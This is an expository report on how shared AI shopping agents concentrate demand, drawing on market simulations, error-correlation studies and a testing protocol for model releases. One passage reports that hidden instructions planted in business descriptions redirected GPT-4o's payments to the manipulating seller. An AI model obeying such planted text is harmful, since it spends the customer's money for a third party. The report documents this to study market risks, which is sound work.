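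Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, use the same reasoning to argue that monoculture need not exclude more people. Once a firm hires its favourite candidate, the runner-up becomes the best one left for the next firm. This argument is weaker for shops, because a watch that one agent buys usually remains in stock. The next agent can buy the same watch, and the runner-up may never sell. Sellers can therefore lose more from a shared algorithm than job applicants do, even when buyers gain.

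In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) measure such exclusion, which they call outcome homogenisation. They divide the rate at which every decision maker fails the same person by the rate expected if the failures were independent. A ratio of 1 means failures coincide only as often as expected by chance.

The same ratio can be calculated for products that no model buys, such as the two staplers in ACES. If each of the three models ignored only those two of the eight staplers, independent choices would lead all three to ignore a given stapler 1.6% of the time (0.25³). All three actually ignore two of the eight, or 25%, so the ratio would be 16. If each model ignored four staplers, including those two, the ratio would be 2.

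Bommasani and colleagues also tested whether systems that share components fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made failures coincide more often. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that companies adapt to their own tasks, gave mixed results. Failures coincided more when developers trained only a small final layer on top of the model than when they retrained the model itself. Two shopping agents built on the same GPT model could therefore differ more or less depending on how each company adapted it.

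In theory, the loss in overall welfare is limited. Hedden and Raghavan report that if firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, total welfare is at least half of the best possible. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also concludes that monoculture poses no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. These results apply to buyers as a group and do not limit how much a single seller can lose.

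Hedden and Raghavan are most persuaded by the objection that a monoculture explores too little. In their simulation, 1,000 people in turn pick whichever of two options has the better record so far. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, nobody tries it again. Society identifies the better option more often when people are in separate groups that don't share information, because an unlucky start in one group doesn't affect the others. An agent that favours products with many reviews could similarly keep a good new product from ever getting enough buyers for its quality to become known.

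### How often different models make the same errors

Using models from several developers protects against shared mistakes only if the models make different ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

Among 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate was 42%, compared with 13%. Pairs from the same company agreed more often, by about 2 percentage points on the Stanford leaderboard and 7 on the Hugging Face one. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies, so shared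 errors may become more common as models improve.

Two models can give the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict without being alike, because some wrong answers are likely to mislead any model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline, estimating from the other models' errors how likely a model is to choose each wrong answer. Agreement counts as evidence that two models are alike only if it exceeds that baseline.

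Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate résumés, a task closer to shopping because it has no factual answer. They simulated 20 firms, each interviewing the quarter of applicants that its randomly assigned model rated highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% (0.75²⁰) if the firms had chosen at random and 75% if they had all used one model. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, since every firm was filling the same job.

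Newer measurements also show that models tend to fail on the same questions. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mix of questions and found an average error correlation of 0.53 within a developer's family of models and 0.46 between families. On a harder set, the figures were 0.40 and 0.38. Switching to another developer's model therefore reduced the overlap in errors only slightly.

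Pairwise correlations can also understate how often every model fails at once. In a larger test, all 67 of Chen's models failed the same 5.2% of 330 maths problems. This is more than twice the rate the pairwise correlations predicted, though it is based on only 17 problems.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. The typical range it cites for human forecasters, 0.1 to 0.3, comes from earlier work and not from people who answered the same questions.

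The evidence for uniformity is less settled when models write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models and found that different developers' models often gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) objects that the study had no human baseline and compared answers to the same request with answers to different requests, a comparison that would make almost any set of answers look alike. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) tested 23 models in 13 languages and included human answers. The models' answers formed dense clusters, while human answers to the same prompts were spread thinly.

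None of these figures can replace the correlation of 0.5 in the sales example. They show whether models make the same errors at one time, whereas the correlation in the formula measures whether their choice shares move together when developers release new versions. Two models could both favour the same watch today and then move in opposite directions with their next updates.

### Whether agents' demand is more uniform than people's

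*LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) argues that agents' demand will vary less than human demand because people differ in income, taste and experience, while language models tend to reproduce average patterns from their training data. The leading models are also trained in similar ways on overlapping text. The paper has no data of its own and relies on earlier studies, including ACES, which had no human shoppers for comparison.

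Comparing choice shares alone wouldn't answer the question, because it doesn't show who gets which product. Suppose 45% of customers prefer watch A and 55% prefer watch B. An agent that picked at random in those proportions would produce the same sales as customers choosing for themselves, but only 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of them would get the watch they prefer. An agent that always bought watch B would satisfy 55%. Varied purchases therefore help buyers only if the variation matches their preferences.

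Personal instructions can reduce this risk. If half of the 10,000 buyers gave instructions precise enough to determine the product, a new release could move only the other 5,000 purchases, and the standard deviation would fall from about 1,000 sales to about 500. Reusens and colleagues point to simulations in which models given different occupations and incomes spent money differently, as real households do. They also warn that models follow such profiles inconsistently, especially when the preferences are uncommon, and may fall back on stereotypes. Buyers with the most unusual tastes may therefore benefit least.

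Purchase histories can supply preferences that users never state. A company can include a user's past choices in the prompt or train a separate model for each user, which is expensive. Cheaper methods describe each user as a weighted mix of a few shared preference patterns. If an agent reorders the same toothpaste each month, a model update would barely affect its choice. A history is much less useful for choosing a washing machine, which people rarely buy. And if an agent made the earlier purchases itself, the history partly reflects an older model's tendencies.

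A company could also route requests among several models, which would reduce common shocks as in the table above. But a router that looks for the best model may keep choosing the same one. Chen gave GPT-5 mini a description of each of 15 models and asked it to pick the best for each question, and it picked the same model every time, the most accurate of the 15. Assigning models at random would spread the risk but send some buyers to a weaker model.

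Combining models' answers by vote has a similar drawback. Hedden and Raghavan argue that pooling many algorithms into one can be more accurate than using them separately, although they doubt that it is practical. Pooling doesn't always improve accuracy when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When there is no right product to choose, voting would also concentrate purchases on fewer products. If a model picks one watch 45% of the time and no other more than 20%, an agent that ran it 101 times and bought the most frequent choice would buy that watch nearly every time.

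The remaining reply is that buyers benefit from a shared choice when the chosen product is better. In that case, concentration means that sellers of worse products lose sales, as they should. Relying on one agent also needn't leave only one seller. In the economic model of *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026), a single agent picks the product with the best balance of quality and price for each buyer. Three competing companies all keep some customers, because buyers who are willing to pay more get higher-quality products. This assumes that the agent knows what each buyer would pay and judges quality correctly.

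Even a biased agent could help buyers if its bias put pressure on sellers. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) describes a model by Ichihashi and Smolin in which an AI skews its recommendations to push down a monopolist's prices. The biases in ACES are not designed to do this. A preference for the top row rewards whichever seller is placed there, regardless of the product's quality or price. If Cottonelle and Angel Soft suit most people equally well, the update that changed Gemini's most frequent choice from one to the other shifted sales between sellers without making buyers better off.

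## What simulated markets show about shared choices

In the calculations so far, a product's choice share stays fixed until a developer releases a new model. In a real market, purchases also change the page. If half of all agents pick the same watch, its seller may run out of stock or raise the price, and either would push later buyers towards other watches. But the watch would also gather reviews faster than its rivals, and every model in the ACES feature tests was more likely to pick a product with more reviews. Researchers can't tell which effect is stronger from choice shares on a fixed page, so they have begun to put agents into simulated markets where prices, stock and ratings change with demand.

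### A freight market with fifty agents

The most detailed of these simulations concerns trucking. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari had 50 language-model agents book transport for 30 simulated days. Each agent acts for a shipper, a company with goods to send, and chooses among 20 carriers. A day runs as follows:

1. Each shipper receives one load, with a random route and a weight of 5 to 30 tons.
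2. Its agent reads a list of carriers, with each one's price, customer rating, number of rated shipments, daily capacity and a score for its speciality. It names three carriers in order of preference.
3. The platform offers the load to the first carrier, then to the second if the first is full, and then to the third. If all three are full, the load goes nowhere and the shipper bears a delay cost.
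4. The shipper reviews each completed shipment. The review is positive with a probability equal to the carrier's true reliability, which the agents normally can't see.
5. Every carrier sets its price for the next day.

The price follows a formula:

new price = old price × [1 + 0.10 × (pressure − 1)]

pressure = (tons carried + tons turned away) ÷ daily capacity

A carrier that can take 50 tons and receives offers of 150 tons has a pressure of 3, so its price rises by 20% overnight. An idle carrier's price falls by 10% a day until it reaches a floor just above cost. Prices can't exceed 1.5 per ton per unit of distance.

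The carriers together can handle 1.3 times the expected demand, so nearly every load fits if the agents spread their loads across carriers. But each carrier can take only 27 to 70 tons a day, or about two to four average loads.

The agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. All used the same prompt, except that ten agents were told to put cost first, ten reliability, ten capacity and ten speciality, while the last ten weighed everything evenly. The study has 226 experimental cells, each covering one simulated month. Language models made about 190,000 choices across 126 of the cells. In the other 100, used for comparison, choices followed simple rules such as picking at random.

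### The first day and the weeks after it

Many agents chose the same carrier right away. In the five default runs, where GPT agents saw all 20 carriers, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on day one. In the market the paper describes in most detail, GPT agents sent up to 38 requests (76%) to the same carrier, the cheapest of the highly reliable ones with a track record. The Claude and Gemini agents also picked it first most often. Thirty-eight average loads weigh about 600 tons, and no carrier could take more than 70 tons.

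Ezaki and colleagues measure concentration as the share of first choices going to the three most requested carriers, with more weight on recent days. Random choice would produce a share of about 0.18. In the default runs, the share averaged 0.79 on day one, fell steadily over the first week and settled at about 0.42. In one run, the early favourite's price reached the ceiling within 13 days, and that carrier's share of first choices dropped from 74% to about 12%.

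When the favourite carrier turned agents away, they tried cheap carriers with few or no reviews, so reviews did not lock newcomers out. One of these carriers had a true reliability of 0.90 but a displayed rating of 0.25, based on four reviews. It carried 81 loads in the month and finished with a rating of 0.84.

To separate the effect of prices from that of capacity, the researchers slowed the price rule to a half and then a fifth of its normal speed, with three runs at each speed. On day two, the favourite's share was 30% at half speed and 41% at a fifth, compared with 23% at normal speed. By day 30 it was 15% to 17% at every speed. Full trucks therefore caused most of the spread in demand, and prices determined how fast it happened. As demand spread, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96 and shippers' surplus (the value of transport minus its price and any delay cost) fell by half.

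An online shop with a full warehouse has no such limit, and the seller may have no reason to raise the price for weeks. The first-day pile-up in the freight market is therefore a better guide to sales of staplers or toothpaste than the later weeks, which resemble markets for hotel rooms, delivery slots or repair appointments.

Prices may also balance supply and demand less well when language models negotiate them. In the freight market, a formula set the prices. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) had models trade in a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both make offers. These markets did not get as close to the price that balances supply and demand as markets of human traders did, and behaviour varied substantially between model families.

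### What the platform shows

When the platform showed each agent a random selection of carriers instead of all 20, concentration depended on the list's length. With GPT agents, the final top-three share stayed between 0.26 and 0.31 for lists of up to ten carriers, then rose to 0.40 with 15 and 0.43 with 20. The share for Gemini agents reached 0.51 with 20 carriers, while the share for Claude agents stayed between 0.25 and 0.31 at every length.

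Much of the rise for GPT and Gemini is a mechanical effect of list length. With three carriers on each list, the favourite appears on only 15% of screens, so most agents can't pick it. The researchers checked this by replaying the first day's choice frequencies with lists of different lengths, without any reaction from prices or capacity. The daily top-three share rose from 0.44 with three carriers to 0.80 with 20. This effect can't explain Claude's results, however, because its agents received the same kind of lists. It is also unclear whether the threshold is ten carriers or half of those available, since the market always had 20.

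Across 30 simulated markets run with GPT agents, final top-three shares ranged from 0.31 to 0.69. About 76% of the variation came from which carriers and loads the software happened to draw, and the rest came from chance events and differences in the information on display. A study of a single simulated market could therefore show either a healthy spread of demand or near dominance, however many agents it included. Drawing more sets of carriers and loads would help more than rerunning the same set, just as more assortments help more than extra runs in tests of shopping pages.

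Replacing the customer ratings agents saw with each carrier's true reliability didn't detectably change the average. With ten runs per condition, the test could have missed a change of up to about 0.1. Reliability also had no effect on whether a load arrived, so agents lost nothing by ignoring it. Accurate ratings could matter much more in a market where bad sellers deliver broken goods.

The platform's most effective change was to show how much capacity each carrier had left that day. The top-three share fell from 0.46 to 0.29 (95% range for the reduction, 0.12 to 0.23), and shipper surplus rose from 0.19 to 0.41. Most of the gain in surplus came from loads that would otherwise not have shipped, so it didn't come at the carriers' expense. Five runs are enough to establish an effect of this size, because every run with the capacity figures had lower concentration at the end than every run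 without them.

A popularity score next to each carrier had no clear effect, and neither did keeping the list in a fixed order instead of shuffling it. The second result is surprising because position had strong effects in ACES, even in text lists. The freight agents had a stated priority and numbers to compare, which may have made position matter less, but five runs are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

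Ezaki and colleagues conclude that what a platform displays matters more than which model its users choose, but their figures don't clearly support this. With all 20 carriers on the list, replacing Gemini with Claude would lower the top-three share by at least 0.20, slightly more than the 0.17 reduction from showing remaining capacity. A better reason to start with the display is that a platform can control it, but usually can't control which models its users choose.

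### Why the models agreed on carriers but not on watches

In ACES, Claude Sonnet 4's choices among the watches differed clearly from those of the other two models, but in the freight market all three developers' models favoured the same carrier on day one. The most likely reason is that the freight list had a clear best option. The carriers had no brands or pictures, only a few numbers each, and one combined a low price with a high rating. The eight watches differed in brand, appearance and features, and the shopper had not stated any needs.

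ACES itself supports this explanation, since all three models usually picked the cheapest listing when listings differed only in price. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. A researcher could do so by giving the freight agents carriers with well-known names, or by removing the brands and pictures from the watches, and measuring how much the agreement between models changes.

The models also agreed only partly on carriers. GPT agents gave the favourite at least 34 of 50 first choices in each test on that market, but one other model, either Claude or Gemini, gave it only 19. The total variation distance between that model's choices and GPT's was therefore at least 0.30. Both chose the same product most often, but their choice shares were as far apart as those of models on a retail page.

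Even this level of agreement may be higher than it would be in practice, because all 50 agents had the same prompt template, answer format and temperature, unlike agents from separate companies. The researchers therefore treat the first-day pile-up as an upper limit.

### Restaurants and contractors

Buyers' agents may also have to talk to sellers' agents. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation, built mainly at Microsoft, in which assistant agents search for a business, ask it questions, receive proposals and pay. In one version, 100 customers look for Mexican food among 300 restaurants, and another version uses building contractors. A customer might want a particular dish at a place with outdoor seating and live music. An order is worth twice the average price of the items if it includes everything the customer wants, and nothing otherwise. The customer's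 gain is that value minus the price paid.

When the software handed each assistant the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. The models differed much more when they had to search. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it may be capable of better results. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but its results did not improve.

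All the models strongly favored the first proposal they received, accepting it in 60% to 100% of cases and rarely accepting the third. The bias was weakest in GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. However, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed almost no preference for any position in the search results, while Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, picked the third of three identical restaurants 57.1% of the time.

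A seller in such a market would gain more from answering quickly than from improving its food, whichever model its customers used. The bias can also concentrate sales when assistants don't agree about quality, because if one restaurant's software always replies first, every assistant that contacts it will tend to buy there. These results come from five runs of each experiment, with models from 2025 or earlier. The market was also static, so restaurants never filled up and agents learned nothing from earlier orders.

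None of these tests shows whether human buyers would have spread their purchases more widely. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) repeated a 2011 laboratory experiment on a market where sellers know more than buyers, using language models in place of people. The agents generally took part more often than people had, but their trade was much more concentrated on a few sellers. This is some evidence that agents' demand is less varied than people's, although a laboratory game with abstract sellers is very different from choosing a watch on a shopping page.

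### Whether models can choose differently on purpose

In a market with limited stock, a buyer does better by avoiding what everyone else wants. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can avoid making the same choice as others. They asked 16 models and 301 people 12 open questions, such as naming a city or a colour, under three sets of instructions. Respondents simply gave an answer under the first set, were offered a reward for matching an unseen partner's answer under the second, and were offered a reward for giving a different answer from their partner under the third. People could earn a $1 bonus, while the models were only told of a reward in the prompt. Each model answered each question 50 times under each set of instructions, giving 28,800 answers in total.

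The table shows the chance that two partners gave the same answer. For two runs of one model, this is the concentration index from the previous section, applied to answers instead of products.

| Partners | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two runs of the same model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

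The models adjusted in the right direction but remained much more alike than people. A 27% chance of matching is what a model would have if it chose evenly among only about four cities. When they should have differed, DeepSeek-R1 matched itself 11% of the time and Google's Gemma 3 27B matched itself 93% of the time. Models that reason at length before answering were better at differing.

Most of the models' written reasoning included the correct strategy, which is to pick something obscure, but two copies of a model can follow it and still pick the same obscure answer. The models had other answers available, since the researchers could get long lists of valid ones from every model. When they asked a model to write out up to 100 answers and then pick one at random, two runs matched only 12% of the time.

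Other changes helped less. Raising the temperature to its maximum lowered the matching rate, but the drop was not statistically significant. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average, though it helped models without extended reasoning. Giving each run a persona based on one human participant's age, sex, occupation, ethnicity and education narrowed the gap with people, but the models still did much worse.

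A model has more to go on when choosing between products with prices and ratings than when naming a colour, but *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) also found that agents competing for a limited resource coordinated no better than people or simple rules. For scarce goods, a company could have its agent shortlist several acceptable products and use ordinary software to draw one at random, which the model can't do properly itself. The buyer would sometimes get a second or third choice but would be less likely to compete with everyone else for the same product.

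### Mixing models as a remedy

The previous section's variance formula suggests that buyers spread over several developers' models face less risk from any one update. The freight study tested whether a mix of models also makes everyday choices less concentrated. It divided the 50 shippers almost evenly among GPT, Claude and Gemini. The final top-three share averaged 0.41, compared with 0.46 when all the agents used GPT, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.075, or 0.23 after correcting for four comparisons).

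The comparison has only five runs with the mix and ten without. If mixed markets vary as much as the GPT markets did, with a standard deviation of about 0.08, the standard error of the difference is 0.08 × √(1/5 + 1/10), or about 0.044. The test would then have had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction of about 0.13, more than a quarter of the original concentration, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Detecting a true reduction of 0.05 as reliably would take about 40 runs of each kind. Ezaki and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell a modest effect from none, but still advise platforms to expect little from mixing.

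The mix's effect on concentration also depends on which model it replaces. With all 20 carriers listed, the top-three shares were 0.43 for GPT in the original five runs, 0.51 for Gemini and no more than 0.31 for Claude. The mixed market's share was 0.41, close to the average of the three. Switching to the mix would probably have made a market that relied on Gemini less concentrated and one that relied on Claude more concentrated. None of the models changed during the simulated month, so the simulation didn't test whether a mix protects sellers from a model update.

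The coordination experiments give stronger evidence for mixing models. When the goal was to give different answers, two different models gave the same answer 9% of the time, compared with 27% for two runs of one model. Mixing probably helps most when no option stands out, since the freight agents had a clear favourite, while a request to name a city has no best answer.

A mix of models also limits the damage when sellers manipulate agents. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses add false awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. Hidden instructions often redirected all of GPT-4o's payments to the manipulating business, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics. If customers used both models, the business would capture only some of them. Mixing models would do much less about the preference for the first proposal, because every model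 in the study had it.

Differences between models can even make a market less stable. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, had six agents forecast the price of an asset over 50 periods. The forecasts feed back into the price:

price = (average forecast for the next period + 3) ÷ 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%, so the asset's fundamental value is 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. But if all six agents forecast 100, the price becomes about 98, so a shared forecast of a high price is nearly self-fulfilling. The researchers define a bubble as a price that stays above 300 for at least three periods.

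In simulated markets with six copies of the same model, 14 of the 15 models tested either always produced a bubble or never did. Another market combined six different models, two of which had always produced bubbles and four of which never had. With these same six models in every run, bubbles formed in 26 of 50 runs, some only after 25 calm periods.

This happened partly because the models adapted to each other. Among copies of itself, Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60. In a market with five trend-following agents, it soon began to follow trends too, earning more than they did but making the price swings larger. GPT-5 Mini also switched strategies, but it reduced the swings.

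The difference between single-model and mixed markets may be smaller than it appears. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini had only six single-model runs each, and a model that produces a bubble in up to about 40% of runs could still produce none in six. An asset market also rewards agents for anticipating what others will do, while a shipper gains by avoiding the options others choose. The result is therefore most relevant to goods that people buy to resell, such as concert tickets or limited-edition shoes. For those goods, testing each model alone could give false reassurance about how the models would behave together.

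### How concentrated the use of models may become

Mixing can only help if buyers use different models. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who choose among competing AI systems. In each step, five users ask a factual question. They usually pick a system that has worked well for them, occasionally try another, and adjust their preferences according to whether the answer was correct. Six systems compete for the first 100 steps, and a seventh joins for the next 100.

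In one scenario, the newcomer was Alibaba's Qwen3, the most accurate of the seven. It took 36.0% of questions after it joined, and the concentration index for systems rose from 0.19 to 0.24. In the other scenario, Qwen3 was there from the start and the newcomer was DeepSeek V3.2, which had average accuracy. Qwen3's share of questions rose from 51.6% in the first 100 steps to 57.8% in the next 100, after DeepSeek joined, and the index rose from 0.32 to 0.38.

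The researchers compare these figures with a "fair share" proportional to each system's accuracy score, which would give Qwen3 28.9% of questions among the seven systems. That standard is debatable because users who care only about correct answers have good reason to ask the most accurate system every time, so a share above 28.9% isn't necessarily unfair. The effect of timing is harder to justify on merit. In its first 100 steps, the same system got 51.6% of questions when it started with the others and 36.0% when it arrived late, though it also faced one more competitor when it arrived late.

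The simulation had only ten users and no margins of error, so it can't predict real market shares. Its users also responded only to correctness, while real users respond to price, habit and whichever assistant comes with their phone. Real users often don't choose a model, because the company that runs the shopping agent has chosen one for them.

If model use became as uneven as in the DeepSeek scenario, having seven models on the market would protect less against swings in sales than if all seven were used equally. In the earlier example of 10,000 buyers and shifts of 10 percentage points per release, and assuming the models shift independently, an index of 0.38 gives a standard deviation of about 620 sales, compared with about 380 for an even split among seven models.

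## Tracking agent choices after each model release

Allouah and colleagues could measure the effect of the Gemini update only because they had already tested the Preview when Google replaced it. A shop, seller or researcher who wants to detect the next change has to record the current version's choices and repeat the test on every release.

### The baseline

The test needs a fixed panel of assortments and saved layouts. A reasonable size is 20 assortments of eight products, each with 200 shuffled layouts. The researcher runs the current version twice on every layout, for a total of 8,000 runs. Another 4,000 runs on pages with randomised prices, ratings and badges give about as much data on feature effects as ACES had for each model.

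The panel should also include a few tasks that any working agent can pass. ACES has six, each with only one listing that fits the request: a fitness watch within $25, toilet paper within $10, a pink mousepad, a pink stapler, an Otterbox phone cover or Colgate toothpaste. Allouah and colleagues found that all seven models they tested passed the Otterbox and Colgate tasks every time. If a new version fails to buy the Colgate, the most likely cause is a fault in the screenshot or the add-to-cart tool, and the researcher should fix it before paying for the remaining runs. The colour tasks are a less reliable check, since Claude Sonnet 4 failed 3.8% of them.

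Between releases, the researcher can run the alias once a month on 100 layouts of each of the 20 assortments, for a total of 2,000 runs. A hundred runs are too few to judge one assortment, because two batches of that size from an unchanged model can easily differ by a distance of 0.15. A permutation test on all 20 assortments together can still detect a broad change, which would justify running the full test.

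### The test on a new release

When the developer releases a new version, the researcher takes six steps:

1. Give both versions the six simple tasks, 50 times each.
2. Run the old version on the fixed panel again and compare the results with its own baseline, to check for changes in the test software or the provider's servers.
3. Run the new version on the same layouts and the same days, as in the paired design described earlier.
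4. Run both versions on ten fresh assortments that have never appeared in a test.
5. Run both versions on the randomised pages to see which feature effects have changed.
6. Rerun any assortment that crosses the threshold on 1,000 new layouts.

The researcher has to set the threshold before seeing the results. With 400 runs per version, the noise floor for an assortment is up to about 0.07. Running one permutation test per assortment at the 0.25% level, instead of 5%, keeps the chance of any false alarm across the 20 assortments at about 5%. The researcher can also require a minimum change, such as ten percentage points in at least one product's share, to avoid alarms about trivial changes.

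A test of this size has about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 40%, even after a correction for all 160 products on the panel. It would detect most losses like those after the Gemini update, which ranged from 16.5 to 25.6 points, but would nearly always miss a rise from 25% to 30%.

Products that cross a threshold often do so partly by luck, so their measured changes tend to be too large. The rerun in the sixth step corrects this bias by estimating the size of the changes from new runs.

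The fresh assortments guard against tuning to the panel. The ACES code and listings are public, so a developer could train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a seller could adjust a title until it did well in the panel. If the new version agrees closely with the old one on the panel but not on fresh products, the panel has stopped representing other products. But with ten fresh assortments, the researcher can detect only a large gap. If the distances vary between assortments with a standard deviation of 0.10, the average distance on fresh products would have to differ from the panel's by about 0.11 for the researcher to detect the difference reliably.

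A fixed panel also becomes outdated. ACES includes iPhone 16 Pro covers, and a model trained after newer phones came out may treat those listings differently for that reason alone. After each release, the researcher can replace a few old assortments with some of the fresh ones but keep most of the panel so that results stay comparable.

### What it costs

The cost in model fees is

cost = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

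Suppose a run uses 2,500 input tokens (the screenshot, prompt and tool description) and 700 output tokens of explanation. At assumed prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the run costs 1.8 cents. Prices differ between models and change often, so a researcher should use current prices in the formula.

| Step | Runs, both versions together | Cost at the assumed prices |
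|---|---|---|
| Six simple tasks, 50 times each | 600 | $11 |
| Fixed panel: 20 assortments, 200 layouts, two runs on each | 16,000 | $288 |
| Fresh products: 10 assortments, 200 layouts, two runs on each | 8,000 | $144 |
| Randomised pages: 20 assortments, 200 pages, one run on each | 8,000 | $144 |
| Rerun of three flagged assortments on 1,000 layouts | 6,000 | $108 |
| Total | 38,600 | $695 |

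Tracking one developer's model would cost about $4,600 a year, assuming six releases and twelve monthly checks. Tracking three would cost about $13,800, which a large brand or a trade association could afford but most small sellers could not. These estimates exclude staff time to collect fresh listings and investigate alarms.

Testing costs rise quickly when agents reason longer or view more screens. If the model reasons for an extra 5,000 output tokens per run, one release test costs about $3,600. If each screen uses 2,000 tokens, an agent that views 20 screens and rereads all the earlier ones at every step takes in about 420,000 tokens per run. That input alone would cost nearly $49,000 per release, before any discount for repeated input.

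### What to report, and when it expires

For someone else to repeat the test, the researcher needs to publish:

- the dated snapshot, the alias, the provider, and the dates and times of the runs
- the temperature, the reasoning setting, the screenshot size, and the full text of the prompts and tool descriptions
- the saved pages themselves, including every layout
- the outcome of every run, including crashes and refusals to buy, and the rule for retries
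- the threshold, the minimum size and the date on which the researcher fixed them
- the results of the simple tasks and of the old version's repeat run

ACES meets much of this standard. Its software saves every step of a run to files, and the researchers released their code and data. But the October 2025 version of the paper is ambiguous about what a seller changes in one experiment. The main text refers to the product's "description", while the prompt in the appendix asks for changes to the title. Someone repeating the work from the main text alone might rewrite the long description on a product-detail page, which would be a different experiment.

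Findings about a model snapshot remain true of that snapshot, but they stop describing shoppers' agents once companies switch to another one. This can happen within weeks, since developers sometimes release new models only a month or two apart. A report should therefore specify when readers should stop relying on its findings, such as after a new release, a failed monthly check, or a change in the agent company's own prompt or tools.

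### What sellers can do

The product-title experiment in ACES is the best evidence on whether sellers can adapt to a particular model. In each category, the researchers picked one product at random from those the shopping agent had bought at least once. They gave GPT-4.1, acting as the seller's adviser, a screenshot of the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products. They asked it to write a title that would make the agent more likely to buy the product, without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords.

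In the mousepad category, the product given a new title was a leather desk pad from Aothia. The new title added the word "Large" and moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" closer to the front. The pad's choice share rose by 21.8 percentage points with GPT-4.1, and most of the gain came from Amazon Basics, MROCO and SteelSeries. Under the same title, the share rose by 5.3 points with Claude Sonnet 4 and by a statistically insignificant 2.0 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evidence for the Claude gain is borderline, because the appendix lists it as significant but the main text omits it from the significant gains.

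GPT-4.1 wrote the new title after seeing its own purchases. The title may have worked best with GPT-4.1 because it was tailored to that model's choices, or because the model tends to choose titles written in its own style. The researchers could separate these explanations by having Claude and Gemini write titles too, and testing every title on every model.

Most rewrites did very little, and a few large gains produced most of the average effect:

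| Shopping agent | Average gain over eight categories | Significant gains | Average of the other six categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | Mousepad 21.8, office lamp 16.3 | 1.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | Phone cover 23.6, toothpaste 9.0 | 1.0 point |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | Toilet paper 15.4, phone cover 9.0 | −0.5 points |

A seller can still benefit from testing titles, because a rewrite costs almost nothing and a few bring large gains. It makes sense to test each new title on several models and keep it only if it helps with at least one and doesn't hurt with the others. The seller should also check that human customers still find the title clear.

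The advantage a seller gains by rewriting its product title may not last. In the ACES title experiment, only one seller could rewrite its title, and all eight sellers on a page can't gain at once because their choice shares add up to 100%. The ACES paper also warns that content tuned to one model may do worse after an upgrade, but the title experiment did not include an upgrade.

Sellers can't choose which model their customers' agents use, and they can't delay an update. They can cut prices to win back lost sales, but this is expensive. A product whose share with Gemini 2.5 Flash had fallen from 35% to 25% would need a price cut of about 20% to regain its lost share, based on the August 2025 coefficients. It is cheaper to avoid depending on one model, for example by selling through several shops whose customers use different agents.

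### Proposals for developers and platforms

Allouah and colleagues propose that developers or independent evaluators publish a *choice profile* for each model on public dashboards. The profile would show how strongly the model responds to position, price, ratings and badges on a standard page. It would not rank the models. Sellers could use the profiles to compare models and releases without each paying for the same tests.

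The researchers also call for "disclosure of impactful updates". They don't define an impactful update, but a developer could announce any release that exceeded a threshold like the one above. This would help sellers more if the developer kept the old version available for some weeks afterwards, so that outsiders could run both versions on the same pages.

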